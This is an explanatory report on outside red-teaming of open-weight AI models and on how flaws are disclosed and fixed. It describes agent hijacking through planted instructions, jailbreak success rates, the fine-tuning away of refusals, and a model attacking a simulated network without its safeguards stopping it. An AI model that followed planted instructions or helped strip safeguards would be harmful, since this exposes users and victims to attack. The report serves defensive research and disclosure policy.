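# Outside red-teaming of open-weight AI models that cannot be patched or recalled

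## Open weights, flaws and outside testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In outside red-teaming, people whom the developer does not employ attack a model to learn how it fails. Testers of ordinary software have long reported faults to the company, which repairs them and sends customers the repair. Publishing a model's weights lets far more people look for its flaws, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Each copy stays as it is until its holder replaces it. Companies and researchers disagree about whether the additional testing is worth this loss of control, and the answer depends largely on the kind of flaw the testers have found.

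### What a download contains

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They store what the model has learned, and a large language model has billions of them. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. Further training produces a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download, whatever else the developer withholds. Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, so the popular label "open source" overstates how open they are. Testers have full access to the finished model but can usually see very little of what went into it.

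Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete working copy of the model. They can run it on their own machines, disconnected from the developer, and nobody else sees what they ask it. They can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on data they choose, and publish the result. A model made by modifying another model's published weights is called a derivative. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run, and more to retrain, which puts some limit on who can do this. But Tse and colleagues point out that this limit protects less than it seems to, because one capable team can strip out the safeguards and upload the derivative for people without those skills to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned more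 than 8,000 entries. The tag usually marks models modified to remove the tendency to refuse. The search count is a crude measure and doesn't show how many people use these models.

A user of an API-served model doesn't have a copy of its weights. They send text over the internet to the provider's computers and get text back. The provider can log or block the exchange, close the account, or switch all users to a different checkpoint at once.

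CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the practical difference between testing open and closed models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the AI testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, three weeks after Z.ai published the model, and ran them on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. To test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it had to send queries through APIs. For the capability tests, it used versions of those models that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off.

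### Which safeguards travel with the weights

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, sorts safeguards by where they sit. Some are in the model itself, chiefly the training that makes it refuse certain requests and the choice of what data it learns from. Others are separate programs around the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. CAISI calls these two groups model-level and system-level safeguards. UK AISI adds procedures, such as checks on who the customer is.

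Such procedures only work when users reach the model through a provider, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one. The developer then loses the ability to detect misuse, control access or withdraw the model, which UK AISI describes as a permanent loss. Developers can still publish a filter with the weights. UK AISI thinks this is worth doing because it prevents accidents, stops unsophisticated misusers and gives other companies something to build into their products, but users can choose not to run the filter.

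Refusal training is part of the weights, so it stays with a model after release, but it does not resist tampering well. UK AISI reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most make the process tedious.

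Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data seems to be the most durable safeguard at present, because it leaves no hidden knowledge for someone who holds the weights to uncover. In work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that such filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. Tse and colleagues write at one point that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, but this is too narrow by their own account, since they also rank data filtering among the most durable defences available.

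Filtering is not a general solution, though. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one in which it made no useful difference to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where harmful and protective skills are closely intertwined.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public uses them, and ran GLM-5.2 with none added, as a person hosting it at home would. The results give a fair picture of what each user gets, but they are a poor basis for saying that one company trains its model to refuse better than another, because the closed models' results also reflect safeguards outside the model.

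### Flaws and the people who look for them

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a common reporting form for AI problems, has the broadest definition of a flaw in current use. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw need not involve malice or actual harm. The paper uses the term "incident" when harm, loss or a breach of policy has happened in the real world.

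Whether a derivative model counts as flawed depends on whose policy is used to judge it. A derivative that answers every question is badly flawed under the original developer's policy, but it works as the person who made it intended.

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. A benchmark scores answers to fixed questions, while a red-teamer whose attack fails changes it and tries again. An outside tester is a person or organization not employed by the model's developer. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially in uses they never thought of, and that outside testers add independence, different expertise and more people. Tse and colleagues note that open weights make testing more realistic, since testers can use the same public tools as an attacker.

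Outside testers are a mixed group:

- Government institutes, above all CAISI and UK AISI, which publish assessments of individual models and sometimes test together.
- Non-profits. Longpre and colleagues consulted several while designing their form, among them Humane Intelligence and Thorn, which works on child safety.
- Academics, who made up 14 of the 49 experts in that consultation, more than any other group, the developers included.
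- Paid contractors, mostly security companies. They count as outsiders because they are not on the developer's staff, but a developer that pays for a test can also decide what it covers. Such companies test uninvited as well. Mindgard, a firm that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that it had jailbroken Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had informed Moonshot, and had heard nothing back.
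- Hobbyists and other members of the public, who post what they find on social media or enter contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every one of the 13 failed at least once.

Open weights make the most difference to outside testers such as hobbyists, who cannot negotiate special access to closed models the way a government institute can.

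### Three kinds of flaw, and who wants each one fixed

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found their categories largely incompatible. The division used here comes from none of the twelve. It sorts flaws by who wants them fixed, because a repair that the developer cannot impose reaches only the holders of the weights who want it. The nearest published parallel is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which gives cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards a chapter each but does not sort flaws by who would want them fixed.

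#### User-harming flaws

A user-harming flaw hurts the person running the model. The clearest example is agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. Agents are models connected to tools so that they can read email, browse websites or run code for a user. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. According to CAISI, agents have this weakness because developers generally build them to take trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single input, with no firm boundary between the two.

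NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents running on the most secure of the three, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' login details. Not every open-weight model does this badly. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none succeeded, although the model still gave way sooner than American closed models to attacks that an automated search had tailored to it.

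The user and the developer both want this flaw fixed, and only the attacker loses if it is. If a better checkpoint exists, people who have the flawed one therefore have good reason to install it, provided they hear about it and it does not break what they have built.

#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to plainly malicious requests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American reference models with 8%, NIST reported. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone probably does not explain the gap.

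Developers, governments and people who could be harmed by a jailbreak's answers want it fixed, but the person using it does not. If that person has the model's weights, they will ignore the update. They may not even need the jailbreak, since they can remove the model's refusals entirely. This is why CAISI treats its prompting results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

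Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Instead, they use a chatbot sold by a company that runs the weights on its own servers. The company controls its copy and has commercial, and perhaps legal, reasons to want flaws fixed, so reporting a jailbreak to it can still do some good.

#### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is knowledge or skill in the weights that could cause serious harm once the safeguards are gone. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer and larger model, attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes expect it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

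Kimi K3 was well behind the most capable American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation was also easier to attack than a real network, because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Even so, the institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

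The problem in such a case is a skill rather than a malfunction, and a "fix" would have to make the model worse at it. Potential victims might want that, and so might the governments responsible for their safety. But a criminal who holds the weights would not switch to the weaker version, and neither would many legitimate users, because the skill that breaks into networks also helps defend them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported.

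The kinds overlap at the edges. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and sometimes no jailbreak is necessary. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten requests to develop working exploits without a stated reason.

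## How a fix reaches an API-served model and a downloaded copy

When an outside tester reports that a model helps with something it is supposed to refuse, the provider can make and deploy the fix itself if the model runs only on its own computers. If the model is open-weight, many other people who run copies of it also have to install the fix.

### Repair on the provider's own servers

An API provider can learn of a jailbreak before anyone reports it, because it sees the traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company guards its models against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One set of filters screens conversations as they happen, and more powerful filters check them afterwards for jailbreaks. Anthropic also pays outside testers for reports and hires firms to watch public forums and black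 markets. Anthropic says two government testers, CAISI and UK AISI, built a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and that the company used it to improve its safeguards.

Staff then have to reproduce the finding and decide how urgent it is. Anthropic considers whether the jailbreak is already public, how many kinds of question it works on, and how much of the model's ability survives it, since jailbroken models often give worse answers. In Anthropic's tests, answers from jailbroken models usually lacked details that a model without safeguards gave when asked the same questions. The company also considers how much work each possible fix would take and how much trouble it would cause legitimate users.

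Developers usually make the fix in the filters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing what a model refuses means retraining it, which is expensive, whereas a filter is a separate and much smaller model. Anthropic's 2025 plan allowed one to ten days for many filter changes, and weeks to months for attacks that expose a deeper weakness and need a new kind of defence. These are planning figures and don't show how long actual repairs took.

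Once the company has a new filter for an API-served model, delivering it is easy. The company installs it on its servers, and every user's requests then pass through it. If the flaw looks too serious to leave open until the filter is ready, the company can switch the model off.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates:

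- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.
- **12 June:** The government placed both models under export controls, and Anthropic suspended them for all users.
- **26 June:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls.
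- **1 July:** Fable 5 came back for users worldwide, with a new filter. Access through other companies' cloud services was to follow.

The Decoder called this a two-week ban, but the public was without Fable 5 for more than 18 days.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the order came, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

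Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was far too minor to justify a recall. When it repeated the tasks on other models, several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in making a flaw in its own product look small, so its judgement of the severity needs some caution. If it is right about Kimi, though, the suspension can't have deprived attackers of much, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and an order to an American company has no effect on copies people have already downloaded.

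The fix was a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable 5 itself. It says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic accepted in order to get the model back.

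The 18 days between the order and its lifting give at most an upper limit on how long the engineering work to repair the jailbreak took. That period also included a joint review of the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government decided when the suspension ended.

### How fast a filter can learn

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers learn to block each new jailbreak soon after it appears, since nobody had found a defence that withstood all of them. The researchers tested this on six families of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations per family from a few successful examples, and the researchers trained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests. They then tested the filter on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions of the kind an attacker might make once the original stopped working.

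After seeing one example from each family, the best method cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 240-fold and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. Without the invented variations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across the two groups, compared with about 1.3% when the full number was used. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

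The experiment counted examples, not hours, so it doesn't show how quickly a company would respond. It also assumed that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because blocking a second attempt is too late when one answer is enough to cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

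Two later projects updated filters repeatedly, one in a working product and the other in a laboratory. Ming and colleagues describe a system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells such a filter. Staff used to take from a few days to a couple of weeks to harden the filter against a new threat, and could handle three or four threats a month. The automated system does it in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In two months it resolved 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These are the company's figures for its own product. Staff must still confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples before the system starts. In the laboratory project, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that leading filters such as LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind absent from their training data. A filter built to keep learning stopped all the attacks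 in the test after a median of two updates, but the test covered only ten known methods.

Ordinary software takes much longer to fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models are changing the search for software vulnerabilities, includes a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the fault. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The comparison somewhat favors AI providers, because a software patch normally removes the fault, while a filter leaves the model's weakness in place and is meant to keep people from reaching it.

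A company also has to act on the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a case from October 2025. Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including screenshots of the model giving instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. He reports that even with those contacts, companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

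Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The results above support their view for jailbreaks that resemble ones already seen. Google's argument is stronger when the weakness is tied to something the model needs to be useful. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after the Fable 5 suspension, lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch.

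### The same report about a downloaded model

If the report concerns an open-weight model, the early steps are easier because the tester and the developer have the same checkpoint, and anyone else with the hardware can confirm the finding. If the developer also runs the model as a paid service, it can add a filter there and protect those customers at once. To protect everyone else, it has to train a corrected checkpoint, publish it and hope that people switch.

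Tse and colleagues write that an update to a downloaded model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and nothing guarantees that they will. They also point out that many applications may be built on a few base models, so an unrepaired flaw in one model can cause related failures in many products.

Someone running a private copy has to hear about the new checkpoint, download it and check that it still does what they need, because it may answer differently from the one they built their product around. A hosting service can make the change once for all its customers, but some may want to keep the old behaviour.

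Makers of derivatives have the most work to do. Their model is an altered version of the old checkpoint, so they have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected weights, then test and publish the result. The fine-tuning may also undo some of the repair. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Users of the derivative must then also decide whether to update, and some of them may have made derivatives of their own.

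The developer can't watch any of this happen. Download counts for the new checkpoint don't show how many people stopped using the old one. Software package updates give a rough idea of how willing people are to switch versions. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined projects built around language models that relied on packages with known security flaws. Projects that moved to a safe version did so a median of 11 days after its release. Updates became rare after about 100 days, and only a small share of projects were dealing with security problems at all.

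Corrected weights probably spread more slowly than package updates, though a study of packages can't show this. A package update usually changes a small part of a program, whereas a new checkpoint is a very large download that can change every answer the model gives.

Even 11 days can be too slow, because an attack may already be under way by the time a willing holder installs an update. *SoK* looked at ordinary software vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to its list of flaws under attack within 90 days of their publication. The median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The sample contains only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited quickly, so it doesn't show how many they ignored.

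### Where the repair stops for each kind of flaw

When a flaw harms a model's users, people who hold a copy have reason to install the fix, and those who don't install it mainly haven't heard about it or find it too much trouble. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, similarly finds in *Public Safety* that harm from a vulnerability is easier to prevent when the person deploying the model also wants the vulnerability fixed than when that person intends the harm. Clear warnings and a corrected checkpoint that behaves much like the old one can therefore help a good deal. The new checkpoint may only partly fix agent hijacking, because the weakness lies in how developers build agents.

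A jailbreak fix reaches hosting services and companies that want their products to refuse, along with their customers. People who have downloaded the model and want the forbidden answers can avoid the fix by keeping the old checkpoint or using a derivative that never refuses. Known jailbreaks also sometimes work on successor models.

A company that runs a model with a dangerous capability on its own servers can keep the capability and control who uses it, as Anthropic did by giving Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Publishing the weights would end that control, and few people would adopt a later checkpoint that lacked the capability. Data filtering helps only if the developer does it before release.

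### What a developer can still do after release

NTIA concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of model weights. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can still take other measures to address a flaw. Most of these measures depend on other companies.

Hosting services have the most room to act. Tse and colleagues consider download platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining points of control, because they can check who their customers are and monitor use. A hosting service can also fix a jailbreak much as a closed provider does. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, two of the three models were open-weight (Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct), and the researchers improved the filter in front of them without changing the weights. A host that wants to stop jailbreaks and keeps enough records to notice them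 could do the same without waiting for the developer. Its customers can still move to a less careful host or run the model themselves.

Developers can help by publishing updated filters as separate downloads. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a much larger model. A company can install a new version without replacing the model its product is built on, so it avoids the main difficulty of adopting a corrected checkpoint. But people can leave the filter out, as they can with any filter published alongside open weights.

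Removing an open-weight model from download sites does less than fixing a model served through an API. UK AISI thinks removal can still slow the model's spread, but people who already have copies can upload them elsewhere.

Derivatives are even harder to remove, because a site first has to recognise them. Researchers have developed ways to infer which base model a derivative came from and to mark weights so that copies can still be identified after changes. A determined person can defeat both methods, but UK AISI considers them useful, as fingerprints are in a criminal investigation. It expects the main obstacle to be getting download platforms to build them in.

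A developer can also release a better model. UK AISI suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. People change models to get better performance, so many who would never install an update that only fixes safety will take one that also improves performance. This works worst on people who chose the old model for its flaw, since they can keep it or use both.

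Old copies can also become less dangerous as they go out of date. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. An old checkpoint's hacking skills likewise lose value as defenders repair the systems it could once break into. Most of what a model might teach someone about making a chemical or biological weapon has no comparable repair, so time offers much less protection there.

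## Coordinated disclosure of flaws in open-weight models

An outside tester who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. The usual practice for ordinary software is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports the flaw privately to the company that can fix it, and both keep quiet until they publish the flaw and the fix together on an agreed date. This period of silence, called an embargo, makes sense because a fix is coming. With an open-weight model, a fix may never reach many of the copies, so anyone who asks for an embargo needs another reason.

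### How software security handles a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports between testers and software companies since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into six phases. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, then develops and tests a remedy. The vendor, the tester or both announce the flaw and the remedy to the public. Finally, the people who run the software install the remedy.

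A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when a tester cannot reach the vendor, the two disagree, or the flaw affects many companies' products. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, helps it develop and test patches if necessary, and helps notify other companies that build on the product.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. Before publication, it shares the details with trusted people who can help, including outside experts and critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk.

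CERT/CC sometimes publishes flaws before anyone can fix them. It explains that testers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. A fixed publication date encourages these testers to wait and also pushes vendors to act sooner.

An embargo can also fail before its end date. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that attackers haven't agreed to it, and that anyone else who notices the flaw is free to publish it. Once attackers are using a flaw, CERT/CC considers the embargo over and wants any available advice published immediately.

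### What an embargo achieves when copies stay unfixed

During an embargo, people keep using a product without knowing about its flaw, but they then get the warning and the remedy together. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without telling people what to do about it can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. In ordinary software, attackers lose that advantage as people install the patch. With an open-weight model, they may keep it for as long as anyone uses the old checkpoint, and a longer embargo would not change that. An embargo is therefore worth keeping only while someone is using the time to protect people, and how long that takes depends on the kind of flaw.

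When a flaw harms users, an embargo works much as it does in software, giving the developer time to train a corrected checkpoint while hosting services prepare to switch. But the developer cannot privately warn most other holders of the weights because it does not know who they are. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers a close parallel, in which unknown companies have built a flawed component into their products. It advises shortening the embargo and putting more effort into publicity, because those companies learn of the flaw from the announcement. It also recommends that, before an emergency, vendors set up ways to reach the companies that depend on them. An open-weight developer could, for example, run a mailing list for people who build on its models.

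An embargo on a jailbreak mainly protects copies that companies run for customers, and any other models on which the same jailbreak works. A short delay gives those companies time to add filters. It does little to prevent misuse of private copies, because their holders can already switch to a derivative that never refuses. The embargo can reasonably end once the main hosting services have had a fair chance to respond, even though every downloaded copy still has the flaw.

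The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair a dangerous capability after release, but other people may be able to fix what it threatens. For example, if a tester finds that a model can discover weaknesses in widely used software, the tester can report each weakness to the software's maker under a normal embargo, and the maker can patch it. This removes only part of the danger, because the model can still find other weaknesses. Biological threats usually have no such patch, so an embargo on a finding about them may have no natural end.

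Embargoes are also more likely to leak the longer they last and the more parties they include, according to CERT/CC. A popular open-weight model may have many hosts, which is another reason to keep the embargo short.

CERT/CC has published at least one notice about jailbreaks, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It includes a statement from DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protections. Such improvements would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

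### Which reports developers accept

Coordinated disclosure needs a company willing to receive the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI.

The companies that did mention such flaws accepted reports of some types much more often than others. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with three of 11 for jailbreaks. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that companies are more willing to deal with flaws that hurt their own customers. The researchers' list of flaw types has no entry for dangerous capabilities. The nearest entry is harmful or insecure output, and ten of 22 policies accepted reports of it.

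Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for rejecting reports. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly. Meta's reason is weak for an open-weight model, because the tester and the developer can run the same checkpoint. OpenAI's reason is much stronger for open weights, at least for copies people have already downloaded. But if the developer cannot fix those copies, it is more important for the report to reach someone else who can act.

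These figures mix companies that publish weights with companies that do not. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, has a narrow policy, for example. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is for security flaws in the company's systems, services and infrastructure, and it "does not cover model safety issues", which have a separate email address. In the policy, the company promises not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but it does not extend that promise to people who report jailbreaks. The policy also generally excludes services the company does not control. That is sensible for a bug in another company's servers, but it leaves a tester to track down each company that hosts the model.

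Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta, which developed the open-weight Llama models, excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model content from its disclosure programme, and that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do the same. Three companies are too few to show what open-weight developers do in general, but the known policies mostly cover conventional security bugs.

Declaring jailbreaks out of scope does not stop testers from publishing them. In CERT/CC's view, a tester's implied obligation to coordinate with a vendor ends once the vendor has reviewed the report and declined to act, and the tester may then publish or take the report to a coordinator. CERT/CC advises vendors to handle an out-of-scope report anyway if they can fix the problem, and otherwise to pass it to someone who can. A developer following this advice could at least forward jailbreak reports to the services hosting its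 model.

### A standard report for several recipients

Several groups have tried to adapt the software disclosure process to AI. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process. Organisers tried the approach at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference. They gave participants a document setting out what the model was for and what was in scope, asked for statistically valid reports, and had an independent panel settle disputes. The statistics matter because a model may give a bad answer once and a good one the next ten times, so a single screenshot can be poor evidence of a flaw.

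In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues identified three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: people are not in the habit of reporting them, there are too few places to report them, and outside testers have no legal protection. They asked testers to report flaws using a standard form they proposed. They asked developers to run programmes that coordinate the disclosure of flaws shared by many models, and to adopt safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith.

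Legal protection is probably less urgent for someone testing downloaded weights than for someone testing a company's service, because testing downloaded weights does not touch the company's computers or put an account at risk. The licence may still restrict what people do with the model, and some outputs are illegal to possess wherever they came from.

FLARE-AI, the reporting form from an overlapping team, puts standard reports and shared routing into practice. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, only three let testers stay anonymous, nine had a route to making a flaw public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues, who made the comparison, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.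 Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed.

The information requested also varied widely between systems, with seven fields on one form and 53 on another. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about the tester's publication plans, although organisations that receive reports said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent.

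A tester using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the tester to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the tester fills in six required fields and can add more detail, including the affected models. The software then suggests developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases that might need the report. The tester chooses recipients from these suggestions and either sends them all the same report or downloads it and sends it by hand. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports.

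This routing suits open-weight models because the developer is only one of several organisations that can act on a flaw. Hugging Face helped develop the system. But Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that pass between models through fine-tuning to future work, so a tester cannot yet count on a report about a base model reaching the makers of its derivatives. They consulted staff at seven AI developers, none of them Chinese, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights. They also have not measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

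The team also warns that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unpatched weaknesses. The risk is greater for open weights because a stolen report about a downloaded checkpoint can stay useful for years.

### What survives of the clearinghouse plan

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them on, much as CERT/CC does for software. It would have four jobs:

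- accept reports all year round and check who is submitting them
- grade how serious each jailbreak is on a common scale
- notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share their fixes
- help the tester publish afterwards, with credit and payment, and release statistics on jailbreaks and how quickly companies fixed them

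The plan assumes that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. This assumption is reasonable for models served through an API, but only part of the plan works unchanged for open-weight models.

Reports of flaws can be accepted and graded even when the flaws cannot be fixed. Independent grading would help because developers have reasons to play a flaw down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove the developer negligent, which gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered. A hosting company with no experts on chemical weapons could also use an outside grade to decide how quickly to act. For open-weight models, grades would have to reflect how much a jailbreak adds for someone who can already run a modified version that does not refuse requests. Many jailbreaks would then rate low for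 private copies and higher for hosted ones.

Besides developers and governments, the clearinghouse would also have to tell hosting services and perhaps download sites. Since each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, the clearinghouse might start with the few hosts that serve the most people. Warning some hosts early is unfair to the others. CERT/CC acknowledges the same problem in software and responds by informing every affected company as soon as possible, which again favors a short embargo.

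Sharing fixes may be the most useful part of the plan for open-weight models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could securely store shared examples for training filters. A host with access to these examples could improve its own filter.

The rule for publication matters most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Testers of open-weight models need the time limit because they could never publish if they had to wait until every copy was fixed. Some paid programmes already impose open-ended silence by contract. The clearinghouse's statistics would also need to change. "Time to fix" has no clear meaning for a downloaded checkpoint, but the clearinghouse could record how long each major host took to block a jailbreak and whether the jailbreak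 still worked on the developer's next model.

Parts of a coordinated disclosure system already exist. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can report it to other affected companies. Those could include open-weight developers, if the jailbreak also works on their models.

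### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

According to Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI, Gleave's non-profit, reports patchable flaws to the developer. It shares unpatched or unpatchable flaws more widely, with other developers, companies that build on the model, policymakers and researchers.

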